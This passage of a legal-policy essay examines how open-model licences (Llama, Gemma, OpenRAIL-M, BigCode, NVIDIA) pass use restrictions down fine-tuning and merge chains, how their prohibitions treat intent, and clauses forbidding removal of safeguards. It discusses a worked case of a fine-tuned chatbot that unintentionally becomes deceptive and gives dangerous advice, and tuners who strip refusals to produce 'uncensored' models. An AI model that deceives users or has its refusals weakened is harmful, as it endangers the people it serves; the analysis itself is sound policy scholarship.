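Mitchell's most useful proposal for unintended misalignment is probably the duty to report back. In the worked case, the deployer may be the first to hear that the chatbot gives dangerous advice, while the tuner has the training data that could explain it. None of the four licences requires the deployer to tell the tuner. Mitchell's proposal would need adapting, because he meant it for reports of violations, and the chatbot could give dangerous advice without anyone in the chain having violated a use restriction.

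### The worked case, link by link

The table shows how each design applies to the chain, assuming everybody follows the rules. The last row covers a recipient whose supplier left out the terms.

| Link | Llama 3.2 | OpenRAIL-M and Gemma | BigCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuner to second person | Copy of Meta's agreement, "Built with Llama", name beginning with "Llama" | Restrictions in the tuner's licence, notice of them, copy of the original licence | Same or similar restrictions in the tuner's licence, copy of the original licence |
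| Second person to deployer | The same duties for the merge, if it counts as a derivative work or contains Llama | The same duties for the merge | The same duties for the merge |
| Deployer to user | "Built with Llama"; duty to supply the agreement unclear | Restrictions in the terms of service, notice, copy of the licence | Same or similar restrictions in the terms of service, copy of the licence |
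| Supplier left the terms out | Use still counts as acceptance | Use counts as acceptance under Gemma; OpenRAIL-M has no equivalent sentence | Use counts as agreement to the use restrictions |

The restrictions are most easily lost at the first step, when the tuner passes the model to a second person. Suppose the tuner uploads the new weights with an Apache 2.0 label and no licence file. This breaches the pass-through clause, but the second person sees an ordinary open-source model and has no reason to look further. Under the Llama, Gemma or BigCode terms, the licensor can argue that the second person agreed to the restrictions by using the model. Under OpenRAIL-M, the licensor would probably have to argue that the second person still needs a licence to the original weights, because the tuner could not give away rights it never had. Whether either argument would succeed against someone who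 never saw the terms is a question of remedies.

BigCode requires people to accept its licence on a click-through page before they can access StarCoder, and Meta has a similar requirement for many Llama models. But none of the four licences requires someone who fine-tunes a model to add this step for the derivative, so it is guaranteed only for the original model.

Merging a fine-tuned model with another model adds a second set of terms. If the other model has a permissive licence, the person merging them can usually satisfy both sets by keeping that licence's notices and applying the use restrictions to the whole merge. Two lists of prohibitions are also compatible in principle, because a person can obey both. However, averaging weights requires models with the same internal structure, so the two models are often derivatives of one base. One tuner may have kept the base model's licence while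 the other dropped it. If the person merging the models then chose the more permissive label, they would fail to pass on the base model's use restrictions, even if the first tuner had passed them on correctly.

A share-alike licence requires derivatives to keep the same or compatible terms. If those terms don't allow extra use restrictions, no licence for a merged model can satisfy both the share-alike licence and OpenRAIL-M. Whoever merges the models would have to get permission from one of the licensors or choose another model.

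Developers can plan around such conflicts. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes EvoLLM-JP, a merged Japanese-language model. One of its parent models had a non-commercial, research-only licence, so the developers applied the same limits to the merged model. They then made a second version from three models under MIT or Apache 2.0 licences, found that it performed similarly and planned to release it under Apache 2.0. This approach depended on reliable licence labels for every parent model, which the second person in the worked case may not have.

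The deployer's duty to pass on use restrictions is weakest under Llama. The Llama 3.2 licence requires a copy of the agreement to be provided "with any such Llama Materials", but a chatbot user receives only answers, not model files. A deployer could therefore reasonably conclude that displaying "Built with Llama" is enough. Under the other designs, the deployer has to put the restrictions in the chatbot's terms of service, which most users will probably never read.

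Even if use restrictions passed intact to every downstream party, they would do little for a user who asks an everyday question and has no forbidden purpose. The terms give this user duties but no protection. OpenRAIL-M holds a licensee "accountable for the Output" that the licensee generates, and Google makes its licensees and their users solely responsible for outputs. These terms suit someone who asks for malware and spreads it, but they fit badly when a user unexpectedly receives dangerous content.

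The licence chain mainly passes on a list of forbidden uses and facts about the model's origin. The name "Llama" shows what the model was derived from, and a notice of changed files shows that someone has altered it. The deployer cannot learn from either that the alteration made the model deceptive or that the tuner tested only its coding skill. BigCode goes somewhat further by requiring documentation of the changes. But a tuner who does not know about the misalignment cannot document it, so the deployer could receive every required document without learning how the model behaves.

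### How often the terms survive

The best evidence on how licences pass from parent models to their derivatives comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which uses data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The derivative's licence label differed from its parent's in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs. The changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. When derivatives of Gemma models changed their label, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Google's restrictions.

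The 15% figure covers licences of every kind, including permissive ones that derivatives have little reason to change, so it is not the failure rate for use-restricted licences. Changing the licence isn't always a breach, because OpenRAIL-M lets a fine-tuner choose another licence as long as it includes the restrictions. A plain Apache or MIT licence does not include them. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel pressure to be open more strongly than they fear legal enforcement.

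The same study also found that a parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and that around 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording suggests they were generated automatically. The second person in the worked case could therefore lose both the restrictions and much of the information about the model.

More studies have examined the step from models to applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They checked that the programs called the models and used a scanner to identify each repository's licences. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licences, which include use-restricted licences, led to repositories that also had a machine-learning licence. The researchers classed 35.5% of all 362,424 links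 as violations, and the great majority of these went from a machine-learning licence to a permissive one.

The 35.5% rate depends heavily on how one defines a violation. With a compatibility table from an earlier study, the rate was 1.1%, and with one from the European Commission's licensing tool it was 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that such tables miss the special terms of AI licences, which is a fair criticism, but their own method can overcount violations. A repository's licence normally covers its code, and a program that loads a model by name may contain no weights. Its author can put an MIT licence on the code without claiming that the model is under MIT. The audit shows that the restrictions are rarely visible where developers would look for them, but it cannot show that 35.5% of these links broke a licence.

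A later audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 complete chains from a training dataset through a model to an application, involving 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. Among chains with a known licence at every stage, machine-learning licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application, and 77.9% of those steps ended in a permissive licence. The higher survival rate does not show an improvement since 2025, because this sample included only models that declared their training data.

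StarCoder provides a direct test of BigCode's design. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used it, 314 did not carry a machine-learning licence. Some of their developers may have put equivalent restrictions in terms of service or product documentation, as BigCode allows, but Jewitt and colleagues would not have detected these because they tracked only licence labels. It is unlikely that most of the 314 did so, but the true number is unknown.

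Licence terms may fail to reach downstream users partly for reasons that have little to do with use restrictions. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) audited chains in which the dataset, model and application all had MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD labels. These licences have only simple requirements, such as keeping the licence text and copyright notice. Yet 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text. Even when a model had both the text and a notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it preserved the notice. Many developers on Hugging Face evidently choose a licence from a menu and never upload the document. A pass-through clause that depends on each person attaching a copy of an agreement conflicts with this habit.

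Few audits have asked developers whether they agree with the findings. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so on a small scale in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*. They examined 12,180 GitHub repositories and the language models and datasets behind them, and found at least one licence conflict in 52% of supply chains. Their measure is very broad, and counts even some combinations of MIT and Apache 2.0 as conflicts. When they reported 60 conflicts to the projects, developers confirmed 11 and had fixed eight by the time of writing. Six of the 11 involved AI-specific licences such as Llama 2's. The other 49 reports reveal little about whether developers agreed, since a developer may ignore a report without disagreeing with it.

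Wang and colleagues also read developers' discussions about licensing. Questions about what a licence meant or allowed made up 21.1% of the discussions about language models, compared with 3.6% of those about ordinary open-source software. Half of the language-model discussions were still unresolved after two years. At least some of the missing restrictions probably result from confusion rather than a decision to ignore them.

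### Adoption and adherence

Use-restricted licences spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found that RAIL licences rose from 1% of licensed model repositories on Hugging Face in September 2022 to 24.0% in January 2024. A follow-up paper, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), found that 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models had use-restricted licences and 61.5% had open-source licences.

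The share had roughly halved, but the number of restricted models had grown from about 42,000 to nearly 79,000 because the site had grown so fast. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first excludes Llama 2 and the second includes Llama licences. The share also depends on how licences are classified. In data collected in April 2025, Jewitt and colleagues put 19.0% of licensed models in their machine-learning category, compared with the 12.1% that McDuff's team reported at about the same time.

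Downloads give a better idea of what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, and annotators recorded the licences of the most popular models. Models with an acceptable use policy made up 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in 2025. The paper's discussion describes licences with use conditions as increasing, which does not match these numbers. In 2025, 31.2% of downloads were of models with no documented licence. Such a model may still be derived from a restricted one, but the person downloading it has no licence label to check.

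The same data suggest that chains are getting longer. Quantised models grew from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, and three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Each repackager adds another party that has to pass the terms on. Merges like the one in the worked case are less common, at 1.3% of downloads in 2025.

None of these figures measures whether people obey the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find code that uses a restricted model but are much less able to detect what people do with the model. The researchers suggest public channels for reporting violations, "fingerprints" that identify a model's origin, and watermarks in its output. In the worked case, a fingerprint that survived the tuning and merging could show the licensor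 that the chatbot descends from its model, but not that the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

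## How the prohibitions treat intent

Even if the licence terms applied to the tuner, the second person and the deployer, the licensor could act against one of them only by naming a prohibition that person had broken. Many of the prohibitions apply only to people with a particular aim, and nobody in the worked case aimed at harm. The others apply whatever the person's aim, but most of them would apply equally to a model that behaved well.

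### Purpose, intention, effect or none of these

The mental element of a clause is what a person must intend, aim at or know in order to break it. A clause may depend on the person's purpose in using the model, on whether they acted intentionally, or on an effect or risk regardless of what they had in mind. Other clauses only name an activity or a subject.

Four documents show the range of approaches to intent: Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), the BigScience OpenRAIL-M licence published by the RAIL Initiative, BigCode's later OpenRAIL-M licence, and Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (version of 21 February 2024). The table sorts examples of their prohibitions but leaves out the clauses on safety measures and "known dangers", which raise separate questions.

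| Mental element | Llama 4 policy | BigScience licence | BigCode licence | Gemma policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Third-party tools "designed to generate unlawful content" | False information "with the purpose of harming others" | Personal data "with the purpose of Harming others" | Impersonation "in order to deceive" |
| Intention | "Intentionally deceive or mislead others" | Uses "intended to" discriminate | "Intentionally defame, disparage or otherwise harass" | Content "intended to misinform" |
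| Effect or risk | Activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm" | Uses with "the effect of discriminating" | Undisclosed automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights | Content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts" |
| None | Unlicensed practice of a profession | "To provide medical advice" | Breaking the law | Unlicensed practice of a profession |

It is not always clear whether a prohibition requires intent. "Harass" and "impersonate" describe things people normally do on purpose, so a court might read an intent requirement into BigScience's clauses on them, although the clauses don't mention it. Google's policy lists the unlicensed practice of a profession both among dangerous or illegal activities and under content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead". It lists automated decisions in fields such as finance and employment only under the second heading,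 so it is unclear whether a bank breaks the policy if it openly lets Gemma decide loan applications and misleads nobody.

The deception clauses in all four documents depend on intent. Meta forbids intentional deception, and Google forbids content intended to mislead. Both OpenRAIL licences forbid false information only when someone produces or spreads it in order to harm others. In the EMERGE benchmark, bad training data commonly led to deception. This would not break the clauses, because the intention has to be the licensee's, and a deployer whose chatbot lies to users has not intentionally deceived them.

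### What BigCode changed

BigCode's licence keeps BigScience's layout, with the restrictions in an Attachment A, so the changes are easy to trace.

| Subject | BigScience, August 2022 | BigCode, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination on protected characteristics | "Intended to or which has the effect of discriminating" | "Intended to discriminate" |
| Personal data | Data "that can be used to harm an individual" | "With the purpose of Harming others" |
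| Defamation and harassment | No mental element | "Intentionally" |
| Impersonation | "Without their consent" | "For purposes of deception" |
| Exploiting vulnerable groups | "In order to materially distort" behaviour | The same words, plus "intentionally" |
| Medical advice | All of it | Only if "intended to be a substitute" for professional advice |
| Courts, policing, immigration and asylum | Information produced "for the purpose" of use there | "Fully automated decision making" there |

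The change to the discrimination clause matters most for unintended misalignment. If a recruitment tool ranks women lower without its deployer knowing, the deployer has breached BigScience's version of the clause but not BigCode's. A companion clause on discrimination or harm based on people's social behaviour or personality changed in the same way.

As worded, a person could break nine of BigScience's 13 restrictions without any purpose or intention. The same is true of only four of BigCode's 14, if malware is treated as harmful by design, as BigCode does. BigCode's revision also broadened some terms by removing the purpose wording from the clause on courts and policing and adding a definition of harm that includes financial and reputational damage. Its licence therefore covers more kinds of harm, but usually only when someone intends them.

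BigCode made these changes late. Its *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License*, an interim version dated 22 December 2022, already had a new clause on malware but kept the effect wording and the complete ban on medical advice. OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, describes the final text as the latest version as of 4 May 2023. BigCode therefore switched to intention wording in the roughly four months between those dates.

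BigCode's explanations do not give a reason for the new wording. The FAQ for the final licence lists the "core modifications", but for Attachment A it names only the malware clause. BigCode's earlier FAQ for the interim version, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, does the same. The licensing passage of *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes the duty to pass on the restrictions but not the new wording. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models, says the revised licence as a whole was meant to be more commercially viable for companies that use and distribute the model, and to promote transparency through documentation such as model cards, but it does not link either aim to intent. It is therefore unclear whether the drafters meant to exclude accidental discrimination.

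In the final FAQ, BigCode repeats BigScience's explanation that the restrictions address harm from "either the intent of the user or the technical limitations of the model". This is in tension with the revision, which left little effect wording. Such wording is a natural way to deal with technical limitations, since a limitation can cause harm without anyone intending it.

### A forbidden use and a property of the model

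Besides the mental element, the other obstacle is grammar, because most of the prohibitions forbid a person to use a model *to do* something. Nobody would say that a cook who cuts a finger while slicing bread used the knife to cut a finger. Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot how to clean an oven and gets dangerous instructions has used it to ask about cleaning.

Misalignment is a property of the model. It is present in the weights even when no one is using them, and it shows when an innocent person uses the model for something other than the forbidden purpose. Deleting "intentionally" from a clause that prohibits a use removes the intent requirement, but the clause still doesn't apply, because the person has not used the model to do the forbidden thing. Conversely, a ban on intentionally training a model to lie would concern a property of the model but still require intent.

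Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) describe this division of labour in *Stronger Together*. They call a licence prescriptive because it sets out which uses of a model are allowed or prohibited, and technical documentation descriptive because it reports what the model can do and how it may fail. They want the documentation to inform the licence, so that known weaknesses lead to suitable restrictions. Their view carries some weight here because two of the four authors, Muñoz Ferrandis and Jernite, also helped write BigCode's licence. In the worked case, however, the weakness appeared after the licensor had written both documents.

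The StarCoder paper warns that the model may still produce personal data, despite efforts to remove such data from the training set. It adds that the licence restricts use intended to generate or spread personal data in order to harm others. If StarCoder reveals someone's email address during ordinary programming, nobody has broken that restriction. For inaccurate, offensive or discriminatory output, the paper tells deployers to test and adapt the model further, for instance with adversarial testing or an added safety layer.

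BigCode's licence refers to misbehaving models in the clause that limits liability. Contributors, meaning the licensor and anyone whose work the licensor has incorporated, are not liable to licensees for damages from "model failure or malfunction". The same clause in BigScience's licence mentions only computer failure. According to the BigCode FAQ, the added words may cover offensive, toxic, inaccurate or biased outputs. The drafters thus foresaw models that behave badly and limited contributors' liability for them, but did not forbid anyone to publish such a model.

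The same FAQ addresses a situation close to the worked case, in which the training data contain malicious code that nobody detected. BigCode advises developers to choose sources they trust, scan the dataset with up-to-date antivirus software, check the code that the model generates and report any new malware. At the time, an antivirus program had flagged 142 files in The Stack, the dataset behind StarCoder. The advice is sensible, but it would probably not have helped the tuner, because antivirus software looks for malicious programs and the tuner's dataset contained ordinary code with security flaws.

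In the interim FAQ, BigCode takes a similar position on sensitive data that a model makes up or reveals, calling it "clearly an unintended output" and a real risk to manage with care. It makes users responsible for following the law and good practice.

### Training, publishing and deploying

The tuner first trained the model, which counts as a use under both OpenRAIL licences. The clauses on harmful purposes and intentions do not apply, because the tuner wanted a programming assistant. The effect clauses do not apply yet either, because nobody has run the model and so it has not affected anyone.

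Among the clauses without a mental element, those on malicious code fit the facts most closely. Flawed code may let an attacker in, but it is not itself an attack. BigCode takes malware to include an intent to harm, and its example of a breach is fine-tuning on code "known to be malicious" to automate the production of malware. The tuner had neither that knowledge nor that aim. Meta goes further and forbids using Llama 4 to do "anything else that could disable, overburden, interfere with or impair" a computer system. Training a model that writes insecure code might fit those words, but if the clause covered the tuner, it would also cover practically everyone who programs with Llama, because every coding model produces some bugs and a bug can impair a system.

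Publishing a model is harder to describe as a forbidden use. The OpenRAIL licences list fine-tuning, running and evaluating a model as examples of use, and cover sharing in separate paragraphs. The lists are open-ended, so publication might still count. Even then, the tuner's purpose was to offer other people a programming assistant, and the second person's was to offer a merged model. Some clauses forbid people to "disseminate" false information or malware, but model weights are not obviously either.

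An effect clause gives the licensor a somewhat better argument against the tuner. If the published model later discriminates, the licensor could claim that publishing it had this effect. But two other people made decisions between the publication and the discrimination, and BigScience's licence does not specify how directly a use must cause its effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that a deployer's system prompt can also bring out behaviour that ordinary tests do not show, which would make it even harder to attribute the effect to publication alone.

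The deployer is the most exposed because the chatbot's answers reach the public. Like the tuner, the deployer had no harmful purpose, but the BigScience licence forbids any use "which has the effect of discriminating", so the deployer can breach it without intending to discriminate.

This could matter for a model tuned on flawed code, since models tuned on insecure code discriminated more in the EMERGE benchmark. A licensor would still need evidence that the chatbot had discriminated against actual people, because the benchmark measures answers to test questions. The clause also does not cover the dangerous advice in the worked case, which the chatbot might give to users regardless of their characteristics.

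Google's policy comes closest to covering that advice. Its list of dangerous, illegal and malicious activities includes generating "content that may harm" individuals, which requires neither intent nor actual harm. Read literally, it applies to both the deployer and the user who received the advice after asking an everyday question. A court could avoid this odd result by reading the policy's opening words, "use ... to", as referring to a person's purpose. The neighbouring items, such as tracking people without their consent, support this reading, but it would exempt the deployer as well as the user.

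### Clauses that cover a subject or an outcome

Clauses without a mental element can apply to the worked case, but mostly by coincidence. Suppose the user asked about a headache and the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a painkiller. The deployer has arguably used the model "to provide medical advice", which BigScience forbids, but the same would be true if the dose were correct. An equally dangerous answer about rewiring a lamp would not break this clause, because it bans a subject whether or not the model is misaligned. BigCode's narrower version would probably not apply even to the painkiller answer, since the deployer of a general chatbot can say that it never intended to replace a doctor.

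Meta and Google forbid the unlicensed practice of a profession instead. Whether a chatbot's answer amounts to practising medicine depends on each country's rules for the profession. The quality of the answer does not decide this, because an unlicensed person who makes a correct diagnosis still has no licence.

Whether the ban on breaking the law requires fault depends on the law in question. Unintended misalignment could breach the licence if, for example, a consumer-protection law holds the deployer responsible for dangerous advice regardless of fault. If the law requires intent or negligence, the clause in effect requires it too. The test is whether the conduct is illegal, not how the model behaves, so a company that uses a perfectly aligned model to process personal data without permission also breaches the clause.

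Meta also forbids using Llama 4 to facilitate activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm". The dangerous advice could count as facilitation, as it might lead the user to do something hazardous. But the listed examples include the operation of heavy machinery and transportation technologies. Read literally, the policy would forbid a warehouse from using Llama to explain correctly how to drive a forklift.

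Some clauses do not cover what a model says. The BigScience licence requires people to disclose that content is machine-generated, whatever the context. A deployer who clearly labels a chatbot complies with this clause even if the chatbot's answers are dangerous.

The RAIL Initiative recognises that the restrictions can be too broad. It suggests that anyone whose harmless use falls under a restricted heading should contact the licensor, who may authorise it. This could help the maker of a carefully tested medical model, if the licensor replies. The suggestion does not address misaligned models whose subject is not on the list.

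### "Allow others to use" and accountability for outputs

The Llama and Gemma policies also contain a broader term, which forbids licensees to let others use the model for the listed purposes. Both the tuner and the second person let others use their models, but the tuner can break this term only if someone further down the chain uses the model for a forbidden purpose. Nobody does so in the worked case, so the term does not fill the gap.

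The word "allow" is also ambiguous, since it could mean knowingly tolerating a misuse or merely making it possible. On the second reading, anyone who published a Llama derivative would be in breach as soon as someone else misused it, which is hard to reconcile with a licence that permits publication.

BigScience's rule on outputs applies even when nobody has misused the model. Under paragraph 6 of the licence, "You are accountable for the Output you generate and its subsequent uses", which could include an answer that nobody intended. But the licence doesn't define "accountable" or set a standard that outputs must meet. The next sentence of the paragraph forbids uses of the output that contravene the licence, which leads back to the same list of restrictions. It is therefore clearer who must answer for an output than whether a bad output breaches the licence.

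The accountability rule may also identify the wrong person. The tuner did not generate the dangerous advice. Either the deployer, who ran the model, or the user, who typed the question, could count as having generated it. Because the licence's "You" includes users, the rule could make the user accountable for advice that endangered them. BigCode left the accountability sentence out of its final licence. Licensees must still not use an output in a way that breaks the licence, but this again depends on what a person does with the output.

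### Whether to require intention

According to Pistilli and colleagues, responsibility looks different depending on whether you consider a person's intentions, the consequences of their actions or the object they are building. The four documents mostly regulate intentions and sometimes consequences. None of the prohibitions discussed here sets a standard for the object itself.

Fairness to tuners is a good reason for a licence to require intent. The random seed alone can determine whether a model becomes misaligned. If a licence prohibited misalignment regardless of intent, two tuners could do the same thing and only the one whose model became misaligned would be in breach.

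An intent test is also more predictable for the licensee. Tuners know their own purpose when they start, but they may not be able to establish how their model will behave, because the measured rate of misalignment depends on the judge and the scoring rules, and they would have to guess which of these a licensor might use. Paragraph 4 of BigCode's licence makes compliance with the restrictions a condition of the copyright and patent grants. With an effect clause, a licensee could therefore lose the right to use the model because of a consequence that nobody had noticed.

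A strict reading of BigScience's ban on medical advice could also cover research on emergent misalignment. Researchers have to create misaligned models to study them, and several teams have done so by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. They then collect thousands of medical answers to score, which no patient ever sees. BigCode's version of the ban clearly would not cover this work, since nobody intends the answers as a substitute for a doctor.

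In BigScience's online discussion *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, the user murawaki objected to a clause of this kind, which requires disclosure of machine-generated text. Murawaki researches linguistic steganography, which hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text and might one day help people evade censorship. The method cannot work if the text is labelled as machine-generated, and murawaki feared that the clause would threaten the whole field if many developers adopted it. BigScience promised to discuss the objection. BigCode's licence limits the disclosure duty to content in a "public context", but it still makes no exception for harmless purposes.

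The main argument for wording prohibitions in terms of effects is that dangerous advice does the same damage whether or not someone meant the chatbot to give it. Intention is also hard to prove, especially for a licensor who sees only a file on the internet. Someone who deliberately fine-tuned a model to discriminate could claim to have wanted a better recruitment tool, and the licensor could not disprove this from the weights. A clause based on effects would let the licensor rely on what the model did to people. It would also give licensees a reason to look for problems, because ignorance would no longer be a defence.

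Mitchell touched on this choice in January 2023, before BigCode published its final licence. He thought that developers who judged themselves "purely" by results instead of stated intentions would write a stronger licence than OpenRAIL-M. He was discussing the motives of people who release models, but the same reasoning supports judging licensees by results. BigCode's revision moved away from judging them by results.

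Prohibiting harmful effects regardless of intent is easier to justify for deployers than for tuners. A deployer chooses the setting and the system prompt, can read the chatbot's answers and can switch it off. The tuner controls none of this after publication. A licensor could reasonably prohibit deployments that have harmful effects, but prohibit training and publication only when the harm is intended. To cover the worked case, the list of effects would have to include physical harm to users as well as discrimination. The clause would also need a threshold, since every chatbot occasionally gives a bad answer.

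A drafter could also make the prohibition depend on knowledge, so that an accidental effect becomes a breach only if someone carries on after discovering it. Contractor and colleagues' sample clause on misinformation works roughly this way. Such a clause would be fair to the deployer and would oblige it to act on the first credible complaint. It would not apply to a tuner who tested only the model's coding skill and so never discovered the effect.

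## Clauses that protect a model's safeguards

A safeguard clause forbids people to remove, bypass or weaken a model's safety measures. It comes closer than any other licence term to regulating the derivative model itself, because someone fine-tuning a model can breach the clause by changing the weights, however the model is later used. Meta, Google and NVIDIA have all written such clauses, but they differ on which measures are protected, how much damage counts and whether the licensee must have intended the damage.

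### Meta's and Google's wordings

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has no safeguard clause. The policy for Chameleon, a Meta model that works with text and images, forbids engaging in or facilitating "any action to circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". The 2025 Llama 4 policy uses nearly the same words but adds "intentionally" before "circumvent", and gives no reason for the addition. The Llama 3 and Chameleon policies are undated, so they don't show when Meta first adopted the clause.

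The word "intentionally" in the Llama 4 clause may change less than it seems to, because "any action to circumvent" already implies a purpose. Someone who fine-tunes a model to be a coding assistant and unknowingly weakens its refusals has not acted for that purpose. Under the Chameleon wording, Meta could still argue that the clause covers anything that in fact removes a safety measure, but the Llama 4 wording rules that argument out.

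The verbs "circumvent" and "remove" also make these clauses hard to apply to a partial loss of safeguards. They hardly describe a model that refuses 90% of dangerous requests after fine-tuning, compared with 98% before it.

Both versions also forbid action "to enable functionality disabled by Meta". It is unclear whether "intentionally" in the Llama 4 policy also applies here, but in both versions "to enable" again suggests an aim. The phrase fits a feature that Meta switched off before release better than an answer the model has learned not to give.

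The February 2024 version of Google's policy for Gemma forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". An attempt requires intent, so the rule covers a person who tries to defeat a filter and fails, but not one who ruins a filter by accident. "Safety filters" is also narrower than Meta's "safety measures", because it more naturally describes a program that screens text than a model's own tendency to refuse.

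The same item forbids people to "intentionally drive Gemma or Model Derivatives" to act in ways that contravene the policy. The rule is unusual because it concerns what the model does, and it could cover training as well as prompting. Someone who trained a Gemma derivative to encourage self-harm might breach it before anyone used the model. But the rule again requires intent, so read literally it applies to researchers who deliberately make a misaligned Gemma model to study it, and not to the tuner in the worked case.

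These clauses suit the case of a tuner who deliberately removes a model's refusals, which is probably the case their drafters had in mind. If the tuner then advertises the result as "uncensored", the licensor has good evidence of intent.

### NVIDIA's clause from 2024 to 2026

NVIDIA publishes models under several of its own licences, and its safeguard clause does not mention intent. Within two years, the company has added the clause, softened it and dropped it from newer licences.

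| Version | Licence | Safeguard clause |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2024 | Open Model License | None |
| 6 January 2025 | Open Model License | Rights end automatically if the licensee weakens a guardrail |
| 15 April 2025 | Community Model License | Weakening a guardrail forbidden, including one in a derivative |
| 28 April 2025 | Open Model License | Same as January |
| 24 October 2025 | Open Model License | Exception for a "substantially similar" guardrail |
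| 15 December 2025 | Nemotron Open Model License | None |
| 2 April 2026 | Open Model Agreement | None |

In the June 2024 text, NVIDIA only "encourages" licensees to take reasonable measures against unintended bias and harm to others. By January 2025, it had replaced this passage with a link to separate "Trustworthy AI" terms. The passage was therefore no longer in the licence by the time the strict rule on guardrails appeared.

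The January version accompanied Cosmos, a family of video-generating models for developers of robots and other physical AI. A licensee who bypasses, disables or circumvents any "safety guardrail" in the model, or does anything to "reduce the efficacy of" one, loses all rights under the licence. The clause also protects other things, including technical limitations, encryption, digital rights management and any "safety guardrail hyperparameter", meaning a setting that controls a guardrail. NVIDIA kept this wording in the version of 28 April 2025.

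NVIDIA (2025) forbids the same acts in the Community Model License, a more restrictive licence for other NVIDIA models. A breach of any term ends that licence without notice.

In the October revision, NVIDIA (2025) grouped all the protected items under the term "Guardrail". Licensees now lose their rights only if they weaken one "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A company can therefore replace a guardrail with a similar one of its own.

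Two months later, NVIDIA (2025) released a new licence for its Nemotron language models without the clause. In it, NVIDIA calls the grant "irrevocable" and ends it only for licensees who sue over alleged patent or copyright infringement by the model or its output. NVIDIA (2026) released a general agreement with the same terms in April.

The older clause remained in use alongside the new licences. Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, came out in March 2026 under the October 2025 version, according to VentureBeat's *Nvidia's new open weights Nemotron 3 Super*. NVIDIA later moved it to the Nemotron licence. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview last updated in August, still lists the Open Model License among at least six licences on Nemotron repositories. For Nemotron Parse, which extracts text and tables from documents, NVIDIA's own pages list three licences, two of which contain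 a guardrail clause. In the overview, NVIDIA advises people to contact the company before relying on any of these licences.

None of the licence texts gives a reason for adding or dropping the clause. VentureBeat suggested that the clause stops people from stripping a model of its safety features "for malicious use", but that was its own interpretation. VentureBeat's summary of the clause mentions bypassing and circumventing a guardrail but omits "reduce the efficacy of", the words most likely to cover an accident.

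Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at NVIDIA who helps lead the Nemotron project, said in a January 2026 interview (Interconnects, *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*) that organisations do better with AI they can customise, and that NVIDIA had come to see more benefit in openness during 2025. This would fit a decision to drop a clause that made customisation risky. But he made the second remark when asked about publishing training data, so it is weak evidence about the licence.

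At least one developer was pleased with the new terms for Nemotron 3 Super. On r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, __JockY__ announced them under the title *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license to remove the rug-pull clauses*. A "rug pull" is the sudden withdrawal of something people depend on. The poster called the change "great news" and welcomed the end of restrictions on modifications and guardrails. The rest of the post is a comparison of the licences that the poster labelled as written by a language model, so it isn't evidence of what developers thought.

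### Whether a trained refusal is a guardrail

The scope of NVIDIA's clause depends on whether a "safety guardrail" includes a model's trained tendency to refuse, or only separate filters and their settings. NVIDIA has never defined the phrase in these licences; the October definition only gives the listed items a shared name.

There is a good textual argument for counting trained refusals as guardrails. NVIDIA defines the "Model" to include its "learnt weights" and parameters. Refusals are stored in the weights, so they are contained in the model more literally than a filter that runs beside it. The phrase "reduce the efficacy of" also suits behaviour that can weaken by degrees. Finally, many chat models come as weights with no filter, so if trained refusals were not guardrails, the clause would protect no safety measure in those models.

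The surrounding words support the opposite reading, that a guardrail is a separate component. Courts often interpret an unclear term in light of the terms around it, which here include encryption, digital rights management and authentication. These are distinct mechanisms that engineers install and other people can switch off. The reference to a guardrail's "hyperparameter" also suggests a component with adjustable settings, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks an answer.

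NVIDIA's documentation gives the best support for this narrow reading. In the model card for Cosmos-1.0-Diffusion, NVIDIA repeats the termination clause and, in the next line, names a separate download, Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail, as "the safety guardrail for this model". According to NVIDIA's *Cosmos 1.0 Guardrail* (2025), the guardrail consists of a list of blocked keywords, a classifier that looks for unsafe video frames and a filter that pixelates faces. NVIDIA also warns in the model card that the video model itself can produce "all forms of videos", including offensive ones. The safety measure NVIDIA had in mind was evidently the separate guardrail.

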